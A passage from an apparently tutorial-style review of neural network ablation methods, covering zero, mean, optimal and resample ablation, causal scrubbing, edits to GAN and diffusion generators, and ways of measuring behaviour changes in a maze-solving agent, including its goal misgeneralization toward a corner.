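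Suppose this channel's total averages 37 with a standard deviation of 8, and a later unit multiplies the total by 0.1. The channel then normally contributes between 2.0 and 5.5 to that unit. Mean ablation, which inserts 37, changes the contribution by at most 1.8 in either direction. Zero ablation lowers it by at least 2.0 in every maze and by 3.7 on average. The average squared change is 0.64 for mean ablation and 14.33 for zero ablation, about 22 times as much. The average drop of 3.7 accounts for more than 95% of the larger figure.

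If the agent behaves badly after we set channel 7 to zero, we can't tell whether it needed the information in that channel or whether the later layers malfunction without the input it has always given them. Zero is also well outside the channel's natural range, so training didn't prepare those layers to handle it.

Channel 121 in the same layer, by contrast, is usually close to zero. Across two small mazes, each shown in four rotations, its total was about 36 in two cases and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. The mean is 12, which is not close to any of the eight totals. It therefore helps to plot a channel's values before choosing a replacement. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes inserting the most common value, which it calls the peak. In these eight mazes, the peak would be about 2 for channel 121 and somewhere between 20 and 55 for channel 7.

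### When the mean does more harm than zero

Morcos and colleagues compared mean and zero ablation by removing increasing numbers of channels from their CIFAR-10 networks. For mean ablation, they took a separate mean for each position in the grid. Accuracy fell significantly faster with mean ablation, even though the table suggests it should be gentler, so they used zero ablation in all their other experiments.

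They don't explain the result, but the ReLU is a likely reason. Suppose a channel is 0 on nine pictures out of ten and 10 on the tenth, so its mean is 1. Zero ablation changes the channel's value on only the tenth picture, while mean ablation changes it on all ten, nine of them slightly. The mean gives the smallest average squared change of any constant, but that is still 9, compared with 10 for zero. Accuracy depends instead on whether the correct class still has the highest score, so small changes to many pictures can lower it more than a large change to a few.

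Removing many channels at once could make this worse. On a real picture, most such channels are silent and a few are strongly active. After mean ablation, they are all weakly active on every picture. Zero ablation gives the next layer an input closer to what it would receive from a picture with few of these patterns.

Other evidence is mixed. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ran similar tests on fully connected networks in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They also mostly used zero, but in a few cases mean ablation harmed the networks slightly less. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) argues that replacing a unit with its mean and passing that mean on to the next layer is better than removing the unit. The result from Morcos and colleagues is therefore best read as applying to their networks and to removing channels in bulk, not as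 a general argument for zero.

### When the choice makes little difference

If μ is small compared with σ, the first two rows of the table are almost the same. The clearest demonstration comes from language models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to find the 1% of a model's units that responded most differently to the two. They then replaced these units' activations and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

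They did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, once replacing activations with zero and once with a mean. The correlation between the two sets of results was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in those five models were between about 0.00001 and 0.0001 in size, while those in GPT-2 were often far from zero.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues inserted a single average over all units in all layers rather than each unit's own mean. In five models, both replacement values were therefore practically the same number, near zero, even for a unit whose activation is normally 20, so the results could hardly have differed.

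The replacement value also affected the random controls. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for units chosen at random. Replacing activations with the mean lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the gap between selected and random units was much smaller. The extra damage from ablating random units presumably comes from the two models where the mean was not close to zero. Researchers can learn little about the selected units from an ablation that harms the network wherever it is applied.

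A convolutional channel's activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so positive and negative values can't cancel to give a mean near zero. The mean is small compared with the spread only if the channel is inactive on most inputs. The choice between zero and the mean is therefore more likely to matter for post-ReLU channels than it was in those five language models.

### The constant that does least harm

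Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the question of how well a network could have performed without a given component. Their answer is to try every constant, in principle, and keep the one that does least damage. If M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) its output with the component held at a, and L a measure of how far apart the two outputs are, the constant is

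a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the inputs

Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and only this loss shows how important the component was. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value itself, which may make the network respond as if to a different input or put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

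Mean ablation can also spoof a signal. Averaging a cheese-tracking channel at each position over the maze agent's training mazes should give a patch of activity near the top-right corner, where the cheese always was. Inserting this average would then give the network a faint signal that the cheese is in the corner, instead of removing the signal.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the current input, and no such replacement does less damage on average than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average damage from inserting the constant a. If the replacement is drawn at random, the expected damage is an average of g over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. All these methods delete the same information, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

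Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences where it has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods was therefore due to spoofing. The components were attention heads and fully connected blocks, so the percentages may be quite different for convolutional channels, although the proof applies to any network.

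There is usually no formula for a*, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss no longer improves. This takes far more computation than finding a mean, and the experimenter has to repeat it for every component.

An approximation shows how the best constant differs from the mean. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) treats the loss on each input s as a parabola in the activation, with slope g_s and curvature h_s at the normal value a_s. If the total curvature is positive, the best constant is

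c* = Σ h_s a_s / Σ h_s − Σ g_s / Σ h_s

The first term is a mean that gives more weight to inputs where the loss is sensitive to the activation. The second corrects for any overall slope. If every input has the same curvature and the slopes cancel, c* is the ordinary mean.

Suppose two inputs have activations 0 and 10, curvatures 4 and 1, and slopes of zero. The mean is 5, but c* is (4 · 0 + 1 · 10) / 5 = 2. The total loss added is 40 for the constant 2, 50 for zero and 62.5 for the mean. Zero adds less loss than the mean here because the network is more sensitive on the input where the channel's activation is already zero. Something similar may have happened in Morcos and colleagues' networks, though nobody has checked.

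Dropout can make zero a reasonable replacement constant. Li and Janson point out that a network trained with dropout has learned to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Dropout also encourages the network to keep the same information in several places. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that zeroing a channel does less harm after training with dropout. This may be because the channel matters less when others carry the same information, or because inserting a zero disrupts the network less.

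Optimal ablation can underestimate a channel's importance when the test set is narrow. If every test picture shows a bedroom, the best constant is one that pushes the network towards answering "bedroom", so the channel looks unimportant even if the network normally uses it to tell bedrooms from kitchens. To avoid this, the test set has to include the alternatives, such as kitchens in this example.

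### Taking the value from another input

Resample ablation replaces a channel's activation with one the channel takes on a different input, so the value is realistic but doesn't match the current input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* builds a general method for testing explanations of how a network works around this idea. Such an explanation specifies which properties of the input each part of the network depends on, which implies that certain activations can be swapped between inputs without affecting the result. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation by making those swaps.

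One of its examples is a network that takes three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Suppose that, according to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C does nothing relevant. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation by its activation on an input that gives the same answer to A's check, such as (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Do the same for B with another input.
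3. Replace C's activation by its activation on any input at all.
4. Let D compute its result from the replaced values, and compare the network's performance over many such runs with its normal performance.

In a larger network, the procedure works backwards from the output, and at each part it picks at random among the inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If performance falls, the explanation is missing something, but it may still be wrong even if performance holds up, because the test only covers which inputs count as equivalent.

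Redwood Research prefer resampling because people who say that part of a network doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still depend on the activations' usual level and spread, so inserting enormous values could affect the output. Resampling keeps the level and spread and breaks only the link with the current input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation, and can produce values that the network never encounters.

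But the inserted value carries information about a different input, so resampling can also spoof. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that relies entirely on one component. Without any information from the component, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component's value comes from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Resampling is therefore a poor measure of how much a component matters, but it is useful for finding out what the component represents, because the network should behave as if it had received the other input.

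### Swapping the cheese channels between mazes

Mini and colleagues used resampling in this second way. They hypothesized that the eleven channels halfway through the maze agent's network depend only on where the cheese is. If so, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both, even though the walls differ. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should act as if the cheese were at that location in the first maze.

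They ran both versions in 200 mazes and recorded whether the agent's most likely action changed at the decision square. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The gap is too large to be chance, and it shows that the cheese's location is part of what these channels pass on. We should not expect the first figure to be 100%, because the new location may lie in the same direction from the decision square as the old one, and the agent often ignores distant cheese. In most of the examples where the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent headed for the top right. But the strict hypothesis predicts 0% for the second figure, and Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also have a weak influence through something other than the cheese.

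A second test measured how far resampling the channels moved the agent's action probabilities, on average, across every free square in 30 mazes. As a control, which the first test lacked, it repeated the measurement with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
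| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained even when the cheese stayed in place. That remaining effect was also larger than the effect of resampling the other channels, which were not thought to track the cheese. So the results fit the claim that these channels carry the cheese's location, but not the claim that they carry only that. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels that happen to affect the agent's actions more than most.

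The small percentages are consistent with the first test. Most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the cheese's location has little effect on the next move. If a maze has 100 free squares and resampling changes the probabilities by 40 points at the decision square and nowhere else, the average change is 0.4 points. That is about the gap between 0.88% and 1.26%, although we can't tell from an average whether the real changes were concentrated like this or spread over the maze.

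The procedure may also have weakened the effect of moving the cheese. In the second test, Mini and colleagues sampled a new maze with randomly placed cheese for each channel, so the eleven channels could have encoded eleven different cheese positions. A cleaner comparison would take the activations for all eleven channels from a copy of the same maze with only the cheese moved. Any change in the agent's behaviour would then have to come from the cheese, because the walls would match.

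## Removing and inserting objects in image generators

In an image generator, inserting a value into a channel can add or remove an object, and the experimenter can see what appears and where.

Most experiments of this kind use the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make that harder. The Progressive GAN generator computes 512 channels, each a 4-by-4 grid, from 512 random numbers. The following layers repeatedly double the height and width of the grids, until the last of 15 convolutional layers outputs the red, green and blue grids of a 256-by-256 picture.

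A classifier's tree channel responds to trees already in the picture. A generator computes its activations before the picture exists, so a channel that is active wherever trees appear may help produce them. If it does, zeroing the channel should remove the trees, and setting it to a high value somewhere else should add one.

### Average causal effect

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, turned this idea into a measurement:

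1. Generate pictures and outline the objects in them with a segmentation network. As in the classifier experiments, use intersection over union (IoU) to find channels that match an object, such as a tree.
2. Choose a set U of channels and some positions P in their grids.
3. Set those channels to zero at those positions and generate the picture x_a.
4. Set them to a constant k at the same positions and generate the picture x_i.
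5. Run the segmentation network on both pictures and compare how much of the edited area the object covers.

For each channel, the constant k is that channel's average activation at positions where the object is present. Each inserted value is therefore ordinary for its channel, although the combination of values across channels may be unusual.

The average causal effect of the set U on the object class c is

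δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c marks the pixels that belong to the class and E averages over random inputs and positions. Dividing by the area that the object covers in unedited pictures makes rare objects comparable with common ones. For example, if doors normally cover 2% of the area, 5% after insertion and 0.5% after ablation, the difference is 4.5 points and the normalised effect is 4.5 / 2 = 2.25. Insertion accounts for 3 of those 4.5 points, so a large effect doesn't show that the object is easy to remove. For individual objects, Bau and colleagues report removal and insertion separately.

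There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels out of 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each channel a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to edit it. Partial ablation replaces an activation r by (1 − α)r, and partial insertion replaces it by αk + (1 − α)r. If r is 4, k is 10 and α is 0.5, the two edits give 2 and 7. Since the picture changes smoothly with α, gradient descent can search for the values that minimise

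−δ(α) + λ‖α‖

The second term penalises large values of α, which favours small sets of channels. The search starts from each channel's IoU with the object, and at the end the experimenters keep the 20 channels with the largest α.

All of this relies on the segmentation network, which can fail on unrealistic pictures. For example, it labeled parts of distorted bedrooms from an older GAN as sky and ground. An edit that only garbled a tree could therefore count as removing it, so it matters whether the edited pictures still look normal.

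### What disappears and what resists

Bau and colleagues (2020) used a generator trained on photographs of churches. They edited a layer of 512 channels, each an 8-by-8 grid in which one position corresponds to a patch of the picture about 32 pixels wide. Zeroing the 20 channels that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The pictures remained about as realistic as before, and the buildings stayed the same.

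Where a tree had hidden part of a building, walls and windows appeared in its place. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. But the edited layer is only 8 by 8, and the later layers might have filled the gap with whatever usually surrounds a wall. Checking whether the building channels were active behind the tree before the edit would help decide between these explanations.

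Some objects are much harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, zeroing 20 channels per object removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes a painting replaced the window.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Conference rooms, for example, nearly always have chairs. The number of channels involved could also explain the difficulty. They found 65 channels that matched sofas or parts of sofas in one layer of a living-room generator, and 31 for tables in a dining-room generator, so zeroing 20 might leave too many in place. Zeroing larger sets would show how much of the difficulty comes from the remaining channels.

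A single channel can also predict an object's presence well without being necessary to produce it. In a kitchen generator, the peak activation of one window channel predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had large windows even though the channel was inactive, so other channels can evidently produce them.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) deals with such redundancy by removing many different combinations of channels. It gives each channel its Shapley value, the average change the channel makes across all combinations of the others being present or absent. In the earlier toy network, where the score is the larger of two channels that both equal 4, each channel's Shapley value is 2, because removing a channel doesn't change the score if the other is present and lowers it by 4 if the other is absent.

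They applied this to a small face generator with 1,987 filters and calculated each filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 faces. Filters in the first layer contributed to whole facial features and those in late layers to edges and textures, the reverse of the usual order in a classifier. The larger scene generators in *GAN Dissection* differ slightly, since almost no channels in their first layer matched objects and most matches were in the middle layers.

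Ablation can also reduce visible flaws in generated pictures. In about ten minutes, Bau and colleagues flagged 20 channels associated with such flaws by looking at the pictures that most strongly activated each channel. Zeroing these channels lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random channels instead gave a distance of 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture 72.4% of the time. The distances were measured on pictures chosen because they strongly activated the flagged channels, so the average picture would improve by less.

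### Why doors do not appear in the sky

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues took the 20 channels that best matched doors in the church generator. They set each channel, at one grid position, to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures and measured the area of new door that appeared.

Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or the sky. The new doors varied in size and style to suit the building. *GAN Dissection* had found the same pattern with a lower inserted value, the average for doors, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting. If the position already contained a door, the edit could make it larger.

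The inserted values were the same each time, so the differences must come from the activations that the experimenters left unchanged. These are the other 492 channels at that position and all the channels at surrounding positions. Later layers combine them with the inserted values, so the result depends on both.

Bau and colleagues followed the edit through the later layers, measuring the change in each channel relative to its usual size. A small change at the edited layer grew and peaked at the twelfth layer, and the effect on the fourteenth layer was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

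Competition between channels may keep a door from appearing when the experimenter tries to insert one into a tree, since the tree channels at that position are still active. Zeroing those channels during the insertion would test this. If a door then appeared, the tree channels had been blocking it, and if not, the wider surroundings probably matter.

Trying the same edit in many places helps show what a channel does. Someone who inserted the door channels only into the sky would have concluded that they had nothing to do with doors. Bau and colleagues also used these edits to make a painting program, in which each brush stroke activates 20 channels for a chosen object and erasing sets them to zero. Setting channels over a chosen region can also steer game-playing agents.

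### Single-channel controls in StyleGAN2

These experiments mostly edited 20 channels together, because objects tended to depend on more than one channel. StyleGAN2, a later GAN design, made it practical to look for single channels with a visible effect. It converts its random numbers into style parameters, one for each channel, which scale the convolution weights. Changing a style parameter roughly multiplies all of that channel's activations by a constant. Doubling activations of 0, 0, 6, 0 gives 0, 0, 12, 0, so the edit makes the pattern stronger without moving it.

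In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) searched for channels that affect only one part of the picture. They calculated how strongly each pixel would respond to a small change in each style parameter, and compared the most responsive area with regions such as hair or mouth. A channel counted as local if the same region matched best in most of 1,000 pictures and no other region did so more than half as often.

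| Pictures generated | Channels tested | Local channels | Region with the most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | Clothes |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | Windows |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | Bed |

Nearly all the local channels were in the middle layers, but not all of them had an effect a person could name. Of the ten most local channels for each region of the face, the researchers judged between four and ten to be meaningful.

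To find a channel for a particular attribute, they compared the average style parameters of faces that had it with those of all faces. They ranked the channels by the size and consistency of the difference, then changed the top 30 by hand and looked at the results. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes. Channel 286 of layer 11 turns hair grey, channel 501 of layer 6 controls smiling and channel 45 of layer 15 controls lipstick. The channel for earrings also affected the apparent gender of the face.

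This search found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of the other ten attributes, but the search by region had already found channels for two of them, arched and bushy eyebrows. Making a face look "young", another of the ten, means changing several channels, because wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own. Whether a single channel is enough therefore depends partly on how narrowly one defines the attribute.

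Wu and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed attributes other than its target, which they call attribute dependency. They adjusted each edit until a classifier's score for the target attribute had moved by a set amount, then averaged the changes in the scores for all other attributes, each divided by that score's usual spread. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single-channel edits changed other attributes less than two earlier methods that edited many channels at once. Wu and colleagues warn that strong edits produce unrealistic faces, for which the classifiers' scores mean little.

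More recent work on StyleGAN has found similar channels. *Generative Fields* (2025) reports that edits to pose and expression in StyleGAN2 depend mainly on a few channels. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes some channels in a generator trained on macaque faces that, when changed one at a time, open the mouth or shift the gaze. The researchers chose these channels by eye, so the result shows that such channels exist but not how common they are.

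### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. Many of these models use a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks its grids to a small bottleneck and then enlarges them. Skip connections carry activations from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so information can bypass the bottleneck.

In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) zeroed bottleneck channels in a U-Net trained on images of churches. They used 35 illusions in which two patches have the same colour but look different to people because of their surroundings. The network's activations also differed between the two patches. Zeroing the 140 channels most sensitive to the illusion reduced this difference at the next layer by 43.8%, compared with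 4.7% for random sets of 140. They had chosen the channels using the same pictures, so they repeated the test on pictures left out of the selection, where the median reduction was 21.8%.

Copying activations from an illusion into a run on a matching picture without the illusion did not measurably shift the colours of the patches in the output of any of four models. We would expect this from a network trained to recover the original pixels, since the patches really are the same colour.

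The illusion-sensitive channels still affect the output, however. Zeroing 140 of them at the layer where the signal was strongest changed the picture only 9–14% less than zeroing random channels did. The illusion itself does not reach the picture, so the channels evidently carry other information as well.

Much recent work on diffusion models involves editing learned combinations of channels instead of single ones. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck of several U-Nets, linked a few of its latents to each chosen attribute, and used them to edit pictures. They divided the change in the target attribute's score by the average change in the other attributes' scores. The ratio was 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for the best competing method. It was only 1.06 for a big nose, so that score changed hardly more than the others did on average.

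With a diffusion model, the experimenter also has to choose when to intervene. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) strengthened the latents for an object in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. In the early steps, this controlled where the object appeared. By the middle steps, the layout was fixed, but edits could still change the style. Near the end, edits affected only fine texture. These latents came from blocks that bring in the text prompt, so the timing may differ for ordinary convolutional channels.

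## Measuring how an agent's behaviour changes

The effect of an edit to an image generator is visible in a single picture, but an agent's behaviour consists of many moves. A researcher who edits one of an agent's channels therefore has to decide whether to measure changes in its moves, their probabilities, its routes or its outcomes. The same edit can look large by one of these measures and negligible by another.

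### Why some moves matter more than others

An agent may never recover from a single mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the worst case. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps and stays lost after the first one. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

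Σ (H − t + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)

where t runs from 1 to H. For 100 steps and a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each, this comes to about 4.9 steps. A classifier with the same error rate would get only 0.1 pictures in 100 wrong on average. A mouse in a maze can usually turn round, so its losses should lie somewhere between the two.

An edit can also change the agent's action probabilities at nearly every step without changing where it ends up. A mouse that moves forward along a corridor with probability 0.9 instead of 0.99 takes a few more steps but still reaches the end.

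It therefore helps to know which moves matter. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines critical states as those where acting randomly gives a much worse result than acting optimally. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) looks for states where the expected return varies most between actions. Both approaches need an estimate of how good each action is. The 2018 paper also reports a less reliable shortcut, which uses only how concentrated the agent's action probabilities are. This shortcut would work badly for the maze agent, because the agent's probabilities are spread out at the square that matters, where it chooses between the cheese and the corner.

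Mini and colleagues used the layout of the maze to test whether the agent preferred the cheese or the top-right corner. A maze has at most one decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Only 5,239 of their 10,000 random mazes had both a decision square and cheese outside the top-right region, so they could measure a preference only in those rollouts.

### Measures at single squares

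The simplest measure is whether an edit changes the agent's most likely action at the decision square. In the resampling test described earlier, that action changed in 40% and 11% of cases. This measure ignores the size of the change in probability. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 in the probability of heading for the cheese can change the most likely action. A drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not, even though it has a much larger effect on an agent that samples its moves. Recording the probability of the first step towards the cheese avoids this problem, and Mini and colleagues did so for some of their other edits.

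Total variation distance takes all the actions into account. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the edit, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two versions never choose the same action. If an edit changes the probabilities of up and right from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Mini and colleagues use the same name for what they describe as an average absolute difference. Averaging over the five actions would give 0.08 in this example, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

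The distance doesn't show which way the agent's preference moved, and averaging it over a maze hides where the change happened, as in the resampling test. The average can also make a decisive change look small. In a full 25-by-25 maze, completely reversing the agent's choice at the decision square would raise the average distance by only 1/337, or 0.3 percentage points, because the maze has 337 open squares. Counting rows and columns from zero, the 169 squares with two even coordinates are always open, and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. Since the maze has no loops, exactly 168 of the remaining squares are open, joining the 169 together.

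To see where the changes are, Mini and colleagues drew an arrow at every square. They placed the mouse on each square in turn, ran a forward pass and calculated

x = π(right) − π(left)

y = π(up) − π(down)

where π is the probability of each action. Drawing the map before and after an edit, and then the difference between the two, shows at a glance which parts of the maze the edit affects. But opposite moves cancel, so an agent that goes up or down with equal probability gets the same zero-length arrow as one that stands still. The map also gives equal space to squares that the agent never visits.

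The probabilities behind the map contain more information than the arrows. This agent has no memory, so they fully determine how it behaves in a given maze, and a researcher could use them to calculate its exact chance of success. Let h_n(s) be the chance of reaching the cheese from square s within n steps. It is always 1 at the cheese, and h_0 is 0 everywhere else. For every other square,

h_n(s) = Σ π(a | s) · h_{n−1}(s_a)

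where s_a is the square that action a leads to. Repeating this calculation up to the step limit gives the success rate that an endless supply of rollouts would approach.

### Measures over a path or a rollout

Multiplying the action probabilities along a path gives the chance that the agent follows it without a detour. This chance shrinks with length even if the agent is equally reliable at every step, which makes near and distant targets hard to compare. Mini and colleagues therefore use the normalized path probability, the t-th root of the product along a path of t steps:

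P = (π(a_0 | s_0) · π(a_1 | s_1) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

If the agent has a 0.9 probability of taking each of the ten steps in a path, P is 0.9, but the agent follows the whole path only 35% of the time. Mini and colleagues use P to measure the effect of their edits to channel 55, which are described in the next section.

Because of the root, P can be high even when the agent almost never follows the path. Suppose a path has 40 steps, and the agent takes 39 of them with certainty but makes the right turn at the fork only 1% of the time. P is then 0.01^(1/40), or about 0.89. P can also be too low, since an agent that steps back once and then carries on has left the direct path but still reaches its destination.

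The success rate over full rollouts measures how often the agent reaches the cheese, which is usually what people care about. But each rollout gives only a yes or a no, so the result is noisy and doesn't show which moves made the difference. A drop in the success rate can also mean either that the agent is heading for a different target or that it can no longer find its way.

Reporting the share of rollouts that reach each target, and the share that reach none, distinguishes a change of target from damaged navigation. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports these shares for the three keys and the gem in Heist. If an edit makes the blue key's share fall sharply, a rise in the green key's share means that the agent has changed target, while a rise in "none" suggests that the edit has damaged its navigation. The maze agent also needs a separate count for "none", because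 it sometimes reaches neither the cheese nor the corner even without an edit. These shares don't measure the agent's route or the time it takes.

A made-up example shows how far the measures can disagree. A maze has 100 free squares, one of them a fork and the rest corridor. In corridors, the agent moves forward with probability 0.99 and otherwise steps back. At the fork, it turns towards the cheese with probability 0.9 and towards the corner with probability 0.1. The path from start to cheese takes 20 steps, and a rollout ends at either destination. One edit lowers the forward probability to 0.9 in every corridor, and the other swaps the two probabilities at the fork.

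| Measure | No edit | Corridor edit | Fork edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest action at the fork | Cheese | Cheese | Corner |
| Average total variation distance | 0% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Normalized path probability to the cheese | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Rollouts that reach the cheese | About 90% | About 90% | About 10% |

The average distance is eleven times as large for the harmless edit as for the decisive one, and the path probability is nearly the same for both. For an agent with two competing targets, the best combination of measures is probably the action probabilities at the decision square and the share of rollouts that reach each target.

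### How two nearly identical mazes exposed channel 121

A 2023 project for the ARENA training programme, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the parts of the maze agent's network that determine whether it goes to the cheese or the corner. Its author published the code as johny-b in *Mouse-in-the-maze experiments*.

The search began with two mazes that differed by a single wall position. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not be responsible for distinguishing them. Some activations vary a lot between any two mazes, so johny-b suggests comparing each difference with the activation's usual spread over random mazes.

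Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out. Its activations come after a ReLU and can't be negative, so their sum is a sensible measure of how active the channel is. The sum ignores position, but the only spatial pattern johny-b found was high values around the mouse.

Rotating the two mazes helped show what the channel responds to. Of the eight sums mentioned earlier, two were high, at about 36. They came from the one orientation of each maze in which the path to the cheese led up, so a high sum went with "up" whichever wall was present.

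The pattern also held in random 25-by-25 mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 area, where it always was during training. The mouse was placed on a random square from which it could move up, and when the sum was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. A high sum predicted this much less reliably when the cheese was elsewhere.

To see how the mouse responded, johny-b collected 1,000 mazes of each kind in which the sum exceeded 30 at the decision square, and recorded the mouse's most likely direction in each.

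| Outcome at the decision square | Cheese inside the training region | Cheese outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse goes up, towards the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Mouse goes up, towards the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Mouse does not go up, cheese is up | 0% | 4.4% |
| Mouse does not go up, corner is up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Outside the training region, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39% of the mazes. The channel therefore still predicted the mouse's action in new mazes but no longer reliably predicted the way to the cheese. The further the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel predicted the way to it. Channel 73 behaved almost identically for "right", which makes sense because the corner is up and to the right.

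From this, johny-b proposes that many channels each push the agent in a direction, some along the path to the cheese and others along the path to the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. Goal misgeneralization would then occur when the push towards the corner is stronger.

The table supports part of this account, but johny-b did not control for distance, and the decision square is on average closer to both destinations when the cheese is in the training region. The table also includes only mazes with a high sum, so we can't tell how often the mouse would have gone up with a low one. Even a large difference between high-sum and low-sum mazes would have been only a correlation, so the next step was to edit the channel.

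### Zeroing channel 121 in 1,000 mazes

If channel 121 pushes the mouse up, zeroing it should help when the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, so johny-b put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and compared full rollouts of the original agent with rollouts in which the channel was always zero. The mazes were 15 by 15, because the agent almost never reaches cheese in that corner of a 25-by-25 maze.

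The edited agent reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes and the original in 40%. Both agents ran in the same mazes, so we can also count the mazes in which both reached the cheese.

| | Original reached the cheese | Original did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited agent reached the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited agent did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

These percentages add up to 98, and the study doesn't explain the missing 2%, which would be 20 mazes if the percentages are shares of all 1,000.

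The overall success rates don't show how results changed in individual mazes. The original agent succeeded in 401 mazes and the edited agent in 523. The edit could have added 122 successes and lost none, or added 523 and lost 401 if the two agents never succeeded in the same maze. The paired table shows that the edit turned 157 failures into successes and 35 successes into failures, so it helped far more often than it hurt.

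McNemar's test uses only these 192 discordant mazes, in which one agent succeeded and the other failed. If the edit made no difference to the chance of success, each discordant maze would be equally likely to favour either agent, like a coin toss. We would then expect about 96 in favour of the edited agent, with a standard deviation of √192 / 2 = 6.9. The actual number, 157, is 8.8 standard deviations higher. The usual form of the test statistic is

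(157 − 35)² / (157 + 35) = 77.5

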